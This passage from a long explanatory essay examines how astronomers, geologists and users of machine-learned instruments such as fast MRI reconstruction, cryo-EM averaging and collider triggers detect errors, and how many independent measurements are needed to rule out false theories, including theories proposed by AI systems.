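As Duhem would have pointed out, the numbers don't show which assumption is wrong. If the ladder alone were to blame, its distances would have to be about 9% too short and the supernovae about 20% more luminous than astronomers think. No single geometric distance is nearly that uncertain. Casertano and colleagues also left out methods in turn. Dropping the Cepheids hardly changed H₀, and replacing the supernovae with methods based on whole galaxies changed it by less than 0.1, though the uncertainty doubled. In a statement quoted by The Brighter Side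 of News in *Our local universe’s expansion rate doesn’t add up, astronomers find*, the team concluded that this effectively rules out "a single overlooked error in local distance measurements".

Several smaller errors in the same direction are harder to rule out, because many of the methods share steps. The main alternative to Cepheids uses old red giant stars, which brighten until helium ignites in their cores at a nearly fixed luminosity. Astronomers look for the sharp drop in the number of stars above that brightness. But this method relies on essentially the same geometric distances and supernovae as the Cepheid method, as Li, Di Valentino and colleagues (2026) note in *CosmoVerse Data Challenge*. The Carnegie-Chicago Hubble Program used red giants to get 70.39, with a total error of about 1.9, which is compatible with either side. Li's analysis of all 35 available supernovae gave 72.1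 to 73.3, and using only certain subsets of them closely reproduced the lower values.

Locating the drop also takes judgement. In eleven fields around NGC 4258, the measured position varied by up to 0.3 magnitudes, equivalent to 15% in distance. Li and colleagues invited people to measure H₀ from public data with the same software. The 26 results had a median of 77.10 and a standard deviation of 7.38, about 3.4 times the error that a typical participant stated. The exercise shows that a stated error can leave out most of the effect of an analyst's choices, but many participants were trainees, so the spread doesn't measure how wrong professional results are.

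Past disputes over H₀ are a reason to suspect the measurements. In the 1970s and 1980s, some astronomers defended a value near 50 and others a value near 100, and they disagreed over calibration, dust and the selection of galaxies. Today's checks are much better, though, so a fault in ΛCDM is a serious possibility. Exame's *Por que a expansão do Universo não 'fecha a conta'?* (2026) describes one proposal, that weak magnetic fields made hydrogen form earlier in the young universe. That would change the true size of the patches and therefore the predicted H₀, but the evidence for it is not yet sufficient. An AI system could generate many theories of this kind, each with a number adjusted to give 73.5, so only their other predictions could test them.

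### Distances from gravitational waves

When two neutron stars spiral together, they emit gravitational waves whose frequency f rises faster and faster. General relativity says how strong the waves are at the source, given how quickly the frequency rises, and detectors record how strong they are on arrival. For a pair seen nearly face on, the distance is roughly

D ≈ 5c ḟ cos i / (24π² f³ h),

where ḟ is the rate at which the frequency rises, h is the strength of the wave at the detector, c is the speed of light and i is the tilt of the orbit. The masses of the stars cancel out. This removes parallaxes, Cepheids, dust and supernovae from the chain at a stroke. It leaves general relativity, the calibration of the detectors, the tilt, and the galaxy's recession speed.

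Astronomers have seen light from only one such merger, GW170817, and its tilt has caused a lot of trouble. They estimate it from a jet of matter that the merger threw out, on the assumption that the jet is perpendicular to the orbit. Gourdji, Deller and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting GW170817 at milliarcsecond scale*, tracked the jet in radio images and found an angle of about 18°, which gave an H₀ of 65.5 ± 4.4. An earlier study had modelled the jet's fading light and found 30.4°, with an H₀ of about 75.5. The change in angle alters the distance by a factor of

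cos 18° / cos 30.4° ≈ 1.10,

so it can shift H₀ by slightly more than the whole disagreement. The galaxy also has its own motion, apart from the expansion, and Gourdji and colleagues had to average over 28 ways of correcting for it.

The other mergers have no visible counterpart, and their redshifts can't be read from the waves alone, because the stretching of the waves makes a lighter pair look like a heavier one. The LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations (2026), in *GWTC-5.0*, inferred the redshifts from the typical masses of merging objects and from catalogues of galaxies. With 236 sources they got a Hubble constant of 71.7, with errors of +9.4 and −7.5, which is consistent with both sides. *Estimating Hubble Constant with Gravitational Observations* (2025) cites a 2018 forecast, which proved far too optimistic, that this method would be accurate to about 2% within five years.

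### How geologists date a rock

Geologists have a shorter chain, and they can test its weakest link better. Uranium-238 decays, through a series of steps, into lead-206. If a crystal started without lead, and no uranium or lead has entered or left since, its age is

t = (1/λ) ln(1 + D/P),

where P is the number of uranium-238 atoms left, D is the number of lead-206 atoms, and λ is the fraction of the uranium that decays each year.

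Physicists measure λ on a bench. A milligram of purified uranium-238 contains about 2.53 × 10¹⁸ atoms and gives off about 746 alpha particles a minute, or 3.92 × 10⁸ a year. Therefore

λ = 3.92 × 10⁸ / 2.53 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

Measuring the decay constant λ of uranium-238 takes a balance, a particle counter and Avogadro's number. If a crystal now contains one atom of lead-206 for every two of uranium-238, its age is ln(1.5)/λ ≈ 2.61 billion years.

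The calculation assumes that the decay constant λ was the same in the past. A natural nuclear reactor that ran about two billion years ago at Oklo in Gabon provides good indirect evidence for this. The samarium there absorbed neutrons much as samarium does today, so nuclear forces have probably hardly changed.

The other assumption, that the crystal was a closed system, concerns the history of one particular crystal, so no bench measurement can establish it. Geologists like to use zircon because it takes in uranium but hardly any lead as it grows, which chemists can check by growing some in a furnace. But heat or radiation damage can let lead escape later. Fortunately, zircon contains a second clock, since uranium-235 decays into lead-207 about six times as fast. Suppose the crystal above recently lost a fifth of its lead:

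| | Closed crystal | After losing a fifth of its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-206 per atom of uranium-238 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Age from this pair (billion years) | 2.61 | 2.17 |
| Lead-207 per atom of uranium-235 | 12.1 | 9.7 |
| Age from this pair (billion years) | 2.61 | 2.41 |

The two ages no longer agree, so the geologist knows something is wrong. Because the loss removed both kinds of lead in the same proportion, their ratio still gives the right age in this example.

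For rocks that contained some of the final product from the start, geologists use an isochron. Rubidium-87 decays into strontium-87, while the amount of strontium-86 stays fixed. For each mineral in a rock,

⁸⁷Sr/⁸⁶Sr = (⁸⁷Sr/⁸⁶Sr)₀ + (⁸⁷Rb/⁸⁶Sr)(e^(λt) − 1),

where λ is now rubidium's decay rate and the subscript 0 marks the starting ratio. Minerals that crystallised together began with the same strontium ratio but different amounts of rubidium. If they have stayed closed, they lie on a straight line whose slope gives the age, and nobody has to guess the starting ratio. Minerals that gained or lost atoms will usually fall off the line.

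A straight line does not always give the age at which a rock formed. If two molten rocks mixed in different proportions, the samples can lie on a line whose slope does not represent an age. Strong heating can also even out the strontium, so that the line dates the heating instead of the rock's formation. In such cases, samarium and neodymium, a pair with different chemistry, would often give a different age, so geologists prefer to date important rocks in more than one way.

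### What these sciences borrow from laboratories

In both subjects, the measurements that need least theory often come from somebody else's laboratory:

| Laboratory measurement | Its use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelengths of spectral lines | Finding a galaxy's chemical elements and redshift | Why the light has stretched |
| Decay rates | Dating rocks, and explaining how supernovae fade | Whether a rock stayed closed, and what made the star explode |
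| Rates of nuclear reactions | Predicting how much deuterium the Big Bang left | Whether the early universe was as hot and uniform as the calculation assumes |

Laboratory measurements, such as those of decay rates and spectral lines, are good checks on theories about the distant universe and the deep past. In 2020, for example, physicists working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy published a precise rate for the reaction in which deuterium captures a proton, and others can repeat the measurement with an accelerator. But such measurements constrain the physics a theory uses more than its account of what happened. An AI system could propose a false history of the Earth or the universe that is consistent with every decay rate and spectral line ever measured.

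### Learning cosmology from simulations

Machine learning adds a longer step to the chain. In 2024 Pablo Lemos and colleagues published a measurement that relied on thousands of simulated galaxy maps. To make each map, they simulated dark matter clumping under gravity in a universe with known parameters, then used a recipe to place galaxies in the clumps. They trained a neural network to infer the parameters from the maps. Given a real map of roughly 100,000 galaxies, the network yielded an H₀ of 64.5 ± 3.8. Its estimate of the clumpiness of matter was more than twice as precise as the one from a standard analysis.

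The positions and redshifts of the real galaxies are independent of the simulations, but inferring H₀ from them depends on the simulations. If the recipe puts too many galaxies in large clumps, the network may attribute a property of galaxies to the universe as a whole. Lemos and colleagues therefore tested the network on maps made with other simulation methods, and it recovered the right parameters. This test is useful because a network can fail it. In 2022 Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained a network to infer the density of matter from a single simulated galaxy, to within about 10%, but it didn't work on galaxies from simulations with different rules for gas and stars.

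The test can't reveal an error that all the simulations share, such as a wrong law of gravity. To look for such an error, cosmologists can run a simulation with the inferred parameters and compare it with something the network never used, such as how much the galaxies' mass bends the light of objects behind them. Comparing the inferred H₀ with the ladder's value is less helpful. The two values differ by 2.3 times their combined error, and if a larger survey raised that to five times, the error could be in the simulations, the ladder or ΛCDM.

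### New tests without repetition

Astronomers and geologists could fairly reply that they can test a theory about an event without repeating it, because they keep finding new evidence. In 1980 a team led by Luis and Walter Alvarez found unusual amounts of the metal iridium in the layer of clay that marks the end of the dinosaurs, and proposed that an asteroid had struck the Earth. That implied a huge crater of the same age, which nobody had found. In 1991 geologists identified it, buried under the coast of Mexico. Later dating put the impact and the extinction within about 32,000 years of each other, some 66 million years ago. This doesn't prove that the impact killed the dinosaurs, but the theory could easily have failed the test.

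New instruments can also improve measurements for the older rungs of the distance ladder. The Gaia mission released its fourth set of data on 2 December 2026, with measurements of more than 400 million variable stars, according to Discover Magazine's *Gaia's New Milky Way Map Charts Nearly 2 Billion Stars* (2026). Chen and Wang expected this release to improve the parallaxes of Cepheids.

Sometimes astronomers can watch the same event again. The gravity of a cluster of galaxies can bend a supernova's light along several paths of different lengths, so its image appears more than once. After astronomers saw a supernova called Refsdal in 2014, several teams predicted when and where it would reappear. It reappeared in December 2015, close to the predictions. Other such predictions have yet to be tested. *VENUS* (2026), a survey of such clusters, predicts that the next image of a supernova called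 Athena will appear in early 2027. *A New Era for Supernova Science with the James Webb Space Telescope* (2026) expects another, Encore, to reappear in about six years.

Larison, Pierel and colleagues (2026), in *SN Ares*, predict that a third will return in 70 years or more. The delay is inversely proportional to H₀, so a delay of 70 years with an H₀ of 73.5 would become

70 × 73.5 / 67.24 ≈ 76.5 years

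with the lower value. Anyone with a good enough telescope could see whether the point of light had appeared, and an error of a few weeks in the date would hardly matter. The developers of an AI system could publish its prediction now. However, the delay also depends on how mass is spread through the cluster, and adding a smooth sheet of mass to the model can change the delay without moving the images. A model with the wrong mass and the wrong H₀ could therefore predict the right date.

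## Machine learning inside scientific instruments

Astronomers can add a smooth sheet of mass to their model of a galaxy cluster without changing where a supernova's images should appear. Similarly, for many instruments on Earth, different objects would produce the same data, so software has to select which one to report. If that software was trained on past data, its output depends partly on those data, so what looks like a new observation may partly repeat old ones.

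### Patterns that leave no trace

Let x be a list of numbers that describes an object, such as the brightness at each point of an image, and let y be the list of readings that the instrument records. For many instruments, apart from noise,

y = Ax,

where A is a matrix (a table of numbers) that gives the contribution of each part of the object to each reading. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) gives two medical examples. A CT scanner records X-ray shadows of the body from many directions. An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, which are the strengths of the coarse and fine waves that add up to the image. In both cases software has to work back from y to x, a step called reconstruction.

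Suppose there is a pattern n for which An = 0. Then

A(x + n) = Ax + An = Ax = y,

so adding n to the object changes nothing in the data. Such patterns always exist when there are fewer readings than unknown numbers.

An instrument that records only x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₃ cannot distinguish the object (2, 3, 4) from (3, 2, 5), because both give the readings 5 and 7. The two objects differ by (1, −1, 1), whose entries cancel in each sum. Adding any multiple of this difference also leaves the readings unchanged, so every object of the form (2 + t, 3 − t, 4 + t) gives 5 and 7.

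A neural network trained on objects whose middle value is usually about 3 will tend to report (2, 3, 4). One trained on objects whose middle value is usually about 2 will tend to report (3, 2, 5). Both reports fit the readings exactly, and repeating the measurement would only give 5 and 7 again. If an AI system predicts a middle value of 3, and the network was trained on the same system's simulations, the network would appear to confirm the prediction even if the true object were (3, 2, 5). The reported result would depend on the AI system even though the readings do not. The A-Lab ran a similar risk when it trained its X-ray software on simulated patterns of the structures it was trying to make.

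Better software can't remove the ambiguity. If none of the three values can be negative, x₁ could be anything from 0 to 5. The safest estimate is 2.5, which could still be off by 2.5. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that the worst-case error of any method, learned or not, is at least half the largest distance between two possible objects that fit the same data. A separate measurement of x₁ would resolve the example completely.

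Noise also hides patterns that change the data only slightly. *The troublesome kernel* (2020) shows that a network which accurately reconstructs two objects with almost identical data will produce false positives and false negatives. Suppose, for instance, that a small tumour changes the data from a brain scan by 0.01. A network that reconstructs the brain correctly both with and without the tumour has to add or remove it when the data change by 0.01, so noise of that size can also make a tumour appear or disappear in the image.

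Iagaru and colleagues showed the effect of noise using a network that sharpens blurred images of handwritten digits. When they trained it without noise, it restored 100 test images almost perfectly, even those of 1, 3 and 4, which they had left out of the training set. When they trained the same design with noise, it invented details in some of the images, more often at the higher of two noise levels. The invented details therefore resulted mostly from the lost information rather than the network's design.

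### Learned reconstruction in MRI

MRI is slow because the scanner collects its frequencies a line at a time. Hospitals can shorten a scan by skipping many of the lines and letting software fill them in. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), Antun, Renna and colleagues tested six early networks for this kind of job, four for MRI and two for CT.

In one test they searched for a disturbance r that was very small but made the difference

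f(y + Ar) − f(y)

as large as possible, where f is the network. For a network called Deep MRI, a disturbance too faint to see produced a wrong image that a doctor could not easily have dismissed as impossible. A conventional method that used no learning was unaffected. In another test they added playing-card symbols and letters to the images to see whether they survived. A CT network that had learned only from pictures of ellipses erased them completely. Deep MRI reproduced them clearly, although it had never seen such symbols, so doing well on one test was no guarantee of doing well on the other.

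They also gave five of the networks more data than the networks had been trained to use. Only Deep MRI's images improved. Images from one other network stayed about the same, and images from the remaining three got worse.

The tiny disturbances were the worst that a deliberate search could find, and ordinary noise may rarely resemble them. Antun and colleagues said that their results did not rule out learned reconstruction, and that someone would have to find out how often the failures occur in practice.

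Much of the available evidence from patients favours learned reconstruction. In *Deep Learning HASTE for Upper Abdominal MRI*, 166 patients had both a conventional scan and a faster one with learned reconstruction. Three readers rated the learned reconstructions higher and saw fewer artefacts in them. *Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* made a better-controlled comparison by applying conventional and learned reconstruction to the same raw data from breast scans. The learned reconstructions had less noise and looked clearer.

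A clearer image may be no more accurate. In *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences*, readers found images of the eye sockets sharper when deep learning had reconstructed them, but were no more confident about detecting anything in them. The abdominal study also found that statistical measures of contrast and grey levels changed significantly, so a program that diagnosed disease from such measures could give a different answer for the same patient.

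Iagaru and colleagues quote a less reassuring study by Hakim and colleagues of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial system. When the researchers used it to speed up head scans, image quality was at least as good as in the standard scan in 95.7% of cases, but new artefacts appeared in 84.8%, often in the brainstem and deep grey matter. In two patients, false marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for signs of disease, though other scans of the same patients showed no lesions there. So a high overall quality score does not rule out new artefacts in most of the images.

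Checking for one particular feature is more informative than asking readers how sharp an image looks. In *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2*-Weighted Images*, Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) looked for microbleeds, which are tiny traces of past bleeding in the brain. They used a different type of MRI scan of the same 69 patients as the reference, so that they could tell real microbleeds from invented ones. They found that a newer learned method improved detection over an older learned one.

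### A cyst that the scanner could not see

Iagaru and colleagues also found a way to check in advance which features a scan could miss. They simulated a brain scan that was eight times faster than a full one. They took a cyst from another patient's image, removed the part that the fast scan would have recorded, and pasted the rest into the brain image. The result still looked like a cyst, but the simulated data and the image that a standard network made from them hardly changed. If the cyst had been real, the network would have missed it.

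In the same test on a mass, removing the recorded part changed its appearance a great deal. Much of the original mass must leave a trace in the data, so it could not simply be an artifact of a reconstruction that fits the data. A fast scan can therefore be reliable for one abnormality and useless for another.

These scans were simulated with a single receiver coil. Hospital scanners have several coils, each of which picks up the signal slightly differently, so fewer patterns stay hidden. The method works only where people know A and the readings depend on the object in this simple way.

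### Reference bias in protein structures

Structural biologists have dealt with a related problem for years. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze many copies of a protein and photograph them with a weak electron beam, because a strong one would destroy them. Each image is so noisy that the protein is barely visible. Software therefore compares each image with a reference picture, rotates and shifts the image to match it as closely as possible, then averages thousands of the aligned images.

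Aligning noisy images with a reference picture and averaging them can create a structure where there is none. In 2009 Maxim Shatsky and colleagues aligned 1,000 images of pure noise with a photograph of Albert Einstein and averaged them, and Einstein's face appeared.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that the software tries 1,000 positions for each noise image, and that the match with the reference at each position is an independent random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of the 1,000 will typically be about 3.2. Because the software picks the best match every time, this false resemblance survives the averaging, while the rest of the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of images. If each image has 10,000 pixels, the correlation between the average of N images and the reference is about

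3.2 / √(3.2² + 10,000/N).

That is 0.71 for 1,000 images and 0.95 for 10,000. More data of the same kind make the false picture sharper.

In 2013, a group published a structure of the protein that HIV uses to enter cells, but the structure may have come from the reference used to align the microscope images rather than from the images themselves. Richard Henderson, Marin van Heel and Sriram Subramaniam each argued that the images contained mostly noise. The group defended its result, but later structures from other laboratories did not support it. Microscopists can reduce the risk by heavily blurring the reference before they align images to it, so that fine detail in the average can't have come from the reference.

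X-ray crystallographers face the same danger when they take the phases, which their detectors can't record, from a predicted structure. The electron map then tends to resemble the prediction, even where the prediction is wrong. According to ScienceAlert, AlphaFold 3's developers acknowledged in 2024 that it could produce "hallucinated structures" in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape, though it often gives these structures low confidence scores.

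Crystallographers have two good checks on a model. They can delete a doubtful part, recalculate the map, and see whether electrons still show up there. They also usually set aside 5 to 10% of the measured X-ray beams and never fit the model to them. A model that fits the other beams much better than these has probably been adjusted to noise. A good predicted model is still a useful starting point. It can save months of work, and crystallographers can correct many of its mistakes if they are willing to revise it to fit the X-ray data.

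### Collisions that nobody can examine again

A crystallographer who suspects a bad reference can go back to the recorded beams, but particle physicists often have no recording to check. When the Large Hadron Collider is running, bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second, too often for its detectors to save every crossing. In the two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, electronics select about 100,000 crossings a second for a closer look, and computers then save a few thousand of those. The detectors permanently discard the rest, about 99.99% of the total.

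For most of the collider's history, people wrote the main rules of the first filter, such as keeping any event with an electron above a certain energy. In 2024 CMS also began to use AXOL1TL, a small neural network that learned from an unselected sample of collisions and keeps events that look unusual. It may well save events that no physicist thought to write a rule for. An event passes if it satisfies any one rule, so the network doesn't reject events that other rules accept. But the filter can keep only a limited number of events, so keeping the network's choices leaves less room for others.

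Physicists correct for the events a filter discards by dividing the number they find by the filter's efficiency, which is the fraction it keeps. If it keeps 30% of a certain kind of event and they find 90, then about 90/0.3 = 300 took place. They often estimate the efficiency by running simulated events through the filter, which works only for events that somebody can simulate. If the filter discards every event produced by some unknown particle, no correction can recover them, and nobody can tell from the remaining data that they are missing.

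Saving some crossings at random gives a partial check. If a detector saves 100 a second in this way, it keeps one in 400,000. Physicists would catch an event that happens 1,000 times a second about every seven minutes, and would soon notice that the filter was rejecting it. An event that happens once an hour would turn up in the random sample about once in

400,000 / (24 × 365) ≈ 46 years

of continuous running. New particles are likely to be rare, so the check is weakest where physicists most need it. The hand-written rules have the same weakness, though physicists can at least read them and work out what they reject.

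### Output to test and output to use as evidence

How much harm an invented detail does depends on how people use it. Burger (2026), in *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology*, distinguishes AI output that suggests something to test from AI output that replaces experimental data. Omics is the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins and other molecules. A false suggestion wastes time and money, but false data can lead directly to a false conclusion.

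The same prediction can be used in both ways. If a chemist uses a predicted protein structure to choose molecules for a binding assay, a mistake in it leads to some failed assays. But if a crystallographer takes phases from the prediction, the mistake may end up in the measured structure. That structure could then enter the Protein Data Bank, where developers would use it to train and test the next generation of models.

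Burger told ScienceAlert that the usual problem is real data distorted by an AI step somewhere in a long chain of processing, rather than a wholly invented discovery, and that an investigator will find the distortion hard to notice. Learned MRI reconstruction is an example, because the patient and the radio signals are real but some of the marks in the image may not be.

Burger thinks some generated data is fairly safe to use. CEA's *Anticipating hallucinated scientific discoveries in biology* (2026) gives the example of a study that compares patients with healthy people. Generating data for extra patients is risky because any invented feature would distort the picture of the disease. Burger argues that generating data for extra healthy people is safer, because errors should make that group more varied, and real patients will then stand out less. As a result, the study may miss a real effect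 but is unlikely to report a false one.

That holds only if the errors add variety. A generator could also produce healthy people who are too alike. Suppose researchers call a value abnormal if it lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from the healthy average, as 5% of healthy people's values do. If the generated group's standard deviation is only 80% of the real one, the cutoff falls to 1.57 real standard deviations, and about 12% of healthy people will count as abnormal. Burger assumes that the generated data are not obviously biased, but somebody has to check that against real people.

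### Do equally good models measure the same thing?

Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, gives a more general account of learned instruments. In the traditional picture, an instrument converts what it senses into a value by a fixed, physically justified rule. Its makers calibrate it, and scientists decide afterwards what the value is evidence for. In a learned instrument, the training data and the designers' modelling choices become part of the measurement procedure. Some of the reasoning scientists used to do after the measurement now happens during it. The instrument's builders may know little about the subject, and its users often can't see the training data.

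Žliobaitė doubts that tools for explaining AI models solve this problem. An explanation may show which pixels influenced a reading without showing whether the reading is valid. That seems right, because in the three-number example, a user with a perfect explanation of the network would learn that it gave a middle value of 3 because its training objects had middle values near 3, but would still not know the object's true middle value.

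Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, proposes a test called measurement stability. If several models come from the same training procedure and pass the same checks, they should give nearly the same reading for the same observation,

m₁(o) ≈ m₂(o),

including in new conditions. As a demonstration, Žliobaitė trained two simple models to infer the air temperature from a set of sensors. Both used humidity, but each had different chemical sensors as well. On later data their average errors were similar, they were about equally well calibrated, and they coped about equally well with added noise. Yet the gap between them changed systematically with the temperature.

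This is Regnault's test of thermometers, applied to software. Žliobaitė concludes that when models fail it, the measurement itself is not well defined and nobody can declare either model the valid one. That goes too far for temperature. Regnault's mercury thermometers disagreed at 350 °C, but he could still look for a better thermometer, and the dataset in this demonstration contained real temperature readings to check both models against. The models may also have disagreed simply because they could fit only straight lines, whereas the relation that nearly fixes temperature from relative and absolute humidity is a curve.

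Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models that share training data tend to share errors. If two models each have a typical error of s, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they typically disagree by

s√(2(1 − ρ)).

If two models each have a typical error of 2 °C and their errors are independent, their outputs typically differ by 2.8 °C. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the outputs differ by only 0.9 °C, though each model's typical error is still 2 °C. Retrained copies of one network would probably be closer to the second case. Žliobaitė accepts that stability is no substitute for accuracy.

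### Trusting an instrument on its record

Conventional software also has to choose among objects that fit the data. A common rule is to pick the one whose values have the smallest sum of squares. For readings of 5 and 7, that is (1, 4, 3), which differs from both networks' answers and may be just as wrong. The networks aren't free of theory either. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, argue that people can build such models with relatively little theory of the subject, but that they still rely on that theory when they apply the models and interpret the results.

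The best version of this reply adds that people have always trusted instruments they didn't understand. A nurse can rely on a mercury thermometer without knowing how mercury expands, because thermometers of that kind have given the right answer many times before. By the same standard, an instrument that uses machine learning and has a long record of correct readings deserves trust, even if no one understands how it works.

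If radiologists compare 300 fast scans with full ones and find no invented lesions, they can be 95% confident that the rate of invented lesions in similar patients is below about 3/300, or 1%. This is useful to a hospital that sees such patients every day.

An instrument's track record is less useful for a discovery, which involves something the instrument has not measured before. For an ordinary instrument, physical theory can help extend the record to new cases. A balance that has weighed 2 grams and 5 grams correctly will almost certainly weigh 3 grams correctly, because the law of the lever doesn't change in between. No comparable law guarantees that a network that handles two kinds of tissue correctly will do so for a third. Ordinary instruments can also fail outside the range where they have been tested, as mercury thermometers did when Regnault used them above 100 °C, but he could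 compare them with an air thermometer.

An instrument's track record is also weaker evidence after an update or retraining, because the new version may respond differently to the same signal. In some fields, instruments have never had a proper track record, because nobody has an independent way to find out the right answer.

### Safeguards

People who want to check an AI system with a learned instrument can take several precautions, which catch different faults:

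| Safeguard | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the raw data | Errors that later or better processing would correct | Anything the instrument never recorded, or threw away |
| Processing the same data without learning | Details that come from the learned step | Patterns that leave no trace in the data |
| Measuring test objects of known content | Features that the instrument erases or invents | Failures on objects unlike the test objects |
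| Including things known to be absent | How often the instrument reports something false | Real things that it fails to report |

The first priority is keeping the raw data, because without them nobody can reprocess the measurement. This requires storage, and at the Large Hadron Collider it is impossible for most events.

The breast MRI study shows how to check a learned image against a conventional one made from the same raw data. Any difference between the two images must come from the reconstruction. A mark that appears only in the learned image is suspicious but doesn't prove an error, because the conventional image may be too noisy to show it. A real feature could also be missing from both images if it is a pattern the scan can't record.

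Test objects need to resemble what people hope to find. The letters and card symbols that Antun and colleagues added show whether fine detail survives, but a network could pass that test and still miss a faint tumour with blurred edges. Developers also shouldn't see the test objects in advance, or they may train the network on them.

To identify proteins, biologists use a mass spectrometer to break them into fragments and weigh the pieces, and software matches each result to a list of known sequences. As Burger describes, researchers routinely estimate how many matches are false by adding decoys, artificial sequences that should not occur in the sample, to the list. Suppose the list contains equal numbers of real and decoy sequences, and the software reports 10,000 matches to real sequences and 100 to decoys. If a false match is equally likely to involve either kind, about 100 of the 10,000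 matches to real sequences are also false, or 1%. Researchers can make this estimate without understanding how the software scores a match, but only if false matches are as likely with decoys as with real sequences. If a machine-learning program had found a way to recognise decoys, the estimated error rate would be too low.

The same idea works for images. Microscopists can run pure noise through their software and see whether a protein appears in the output. Radiologists can check how often a learned reconstruction shows a lesion in people whose full scans show none.

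None of these precautions adds the missing information, so sometimes another measurement is necessary, though it can be small. In the three-number example, one reading of x₁ is enough, while a second reading of x₁ + x₂ would not help. A hospital could use the pasting test of Iagaru and colleagues to check whether a fast scan would record a certain kind of cyst. If it wouldn't, the radiologist could order full scans for patients whose treatment would change if they had that cyst, and fast scans for everyone else.

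## How many measurements it takes to catch a false theory

A measurement that only repeats an earlier one rules out no further theories, so it makes sense to check how independent measurements are before counting them.

In the most favourable case, they are all independent. Suppose an AI system produces M false theories about the same thing, and each agrees with any one measurement by luck with probability p. After k measurements, the average number of false theories left is

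M × pᵏ.

If the instrument can distinguish ten readings, and the false theories' predictions are spread evenly over them, then a false theory has a probability of p = 0.1 of passing each measurement. Of a million false theories, an average of 1,000 survive three measurements and one survives six. The chance that at least one survives six measurements is still about 63%, and it takes eight to bring that chance down to 1%.

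The number of measurements needed depends heavily on p, the chance that a false theory passes each one. If each measurement is precise enough to make p = 0.01, three will reduce a million false theories to about one. If each is a yes-or-no question that a false theory gets right half the time, it takes 20.

Extra tests also raise the chance of rejecting the true theory, since a faulty instrument or a wrong background assumption can make it fail a test. If that happens in 5% of tests, the true theory has only a 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% chance of passing eight tests. A failed test is therefore worth repeating before the theory is rejected.

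### When some false theories always pass

Now suppose that 5% of the false theories share an error with the measuring process and pass every time. This could happen if developers had trained a learned instrument on the same simulations as the AI system that proposed the theories. The number of survivors becomes

50,000 + 950,000 × 0.1ᵏ.

| Measurements | Survivors if all tests are independent | Survivors if 5% share an error with the tests |
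|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 50,950 |
| 6 | 1 | 50,001 |
| 9 | 0.001 | 50,000 |

After three measurements, 98% of the surviving theories are ones that this kind of measurement cannot catch. More measurements of the same kind would do little except add to the number of tests these theories have passed. A single measurement with a different source of error, which these theories pass only one time in ten, would cut their number from 50,000 to 5,000.

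The 5% is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true share for any science. But even a small share would matter, because if only one false theory in 10,000 shared the error, 100 would still survive.

Partly shared errors are more common than completely shared ones. If the errors of n measurements have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

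independent measurements. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred measurements are worth about nine, and no number of them is worth more than ten.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that anyone overseeing AI research faces this problem even when each result is sound and states its own uncertainty correctly. Somebody still has to combine the results, and treating related uncertainties as separate leads to overconfidence. AI makes this harder by producing more results, with more hidden connections between them. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that existing proposals for using AI to help people supervise AI, such as having systems debate each other, can solve the problem. They are writing about the safety of AI systems, which people often cannot measure directly. A chemist or physicist is better off, because a different instrument may give a result whose errors are unrelated to those of the earlier ones.

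### Where the calculation fails

The formula assumes that every false theory has the same chance of passing, which is unrealistic. Suppose half of the million pass each test with probability 0.01 and half with probability 0.19. The average is still 0.1, but six tests leave

500,000 × 0.19⁶ ≈ 24

theories instead of one. The theories that pass early tests tend to be those for which such tests are easy, so later tests of the same kind remove fewer of them than the simple formula predicts.

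Assuming that the measurements are independent is even worse. The transformer that predicted orbits would have passed thousands more tests on planetary positions, because they were nearly the same test repeated. Perrin's counts at different heights were related in a similar way.

The number M is also hard to estimate. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so if M counted every possible theory, no number of measurements would be enough. In practice scientists seriously consider only a few theories. With ten false candidates and p = 0.1, an average of 0.1 false candidates remain after two tests, which helps to explain why scientists have often settled disputes with a few experiments. But the true theory may not be among the candidates, in which case a theory is false even if it is the only one to pass every test.

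An AI system can propose far more candidates than people can, but those candidates may not differ much from one another. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, gave about a hundred papers in materials science and biology to 12 AI models from four providers and asked for new hypotheses that would extend the work. They estimated how many distinct ideas the answers contained. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ones, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6.

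Similarity between theories doesn't change the average number of survivors, but it makes the actual number vary more. If a million theories are really one theory in slightly different words, they pass or fail together. Six tests then eliminate all of them in nearly every case, and none of them in one case out of a million.

### Prediction and accommodation

A measurement reduces the number of false theories only if they could have failed it. If somebody adjusts a theory until it matches a known fact, the theory will match whether or not it is true, so p = 1. Suppose there are six published facts, and people adjusted all million theories to match four of them. Only the other two can still rule out false theories, and they leave 10,000 instead of the one that would remain if all six were tests.

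Philosophers say that a theory built to fit a known fact accommodates the fact instead of predicting it, and they have long disagreed about how much the difference matters. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell gave theories special credit for successful predictions. John Stuart Mill thought such predictions mainly impressed the uninformed, because in his view a fact supports a theory equally well whether people learn of it before or after the theory is proposed.

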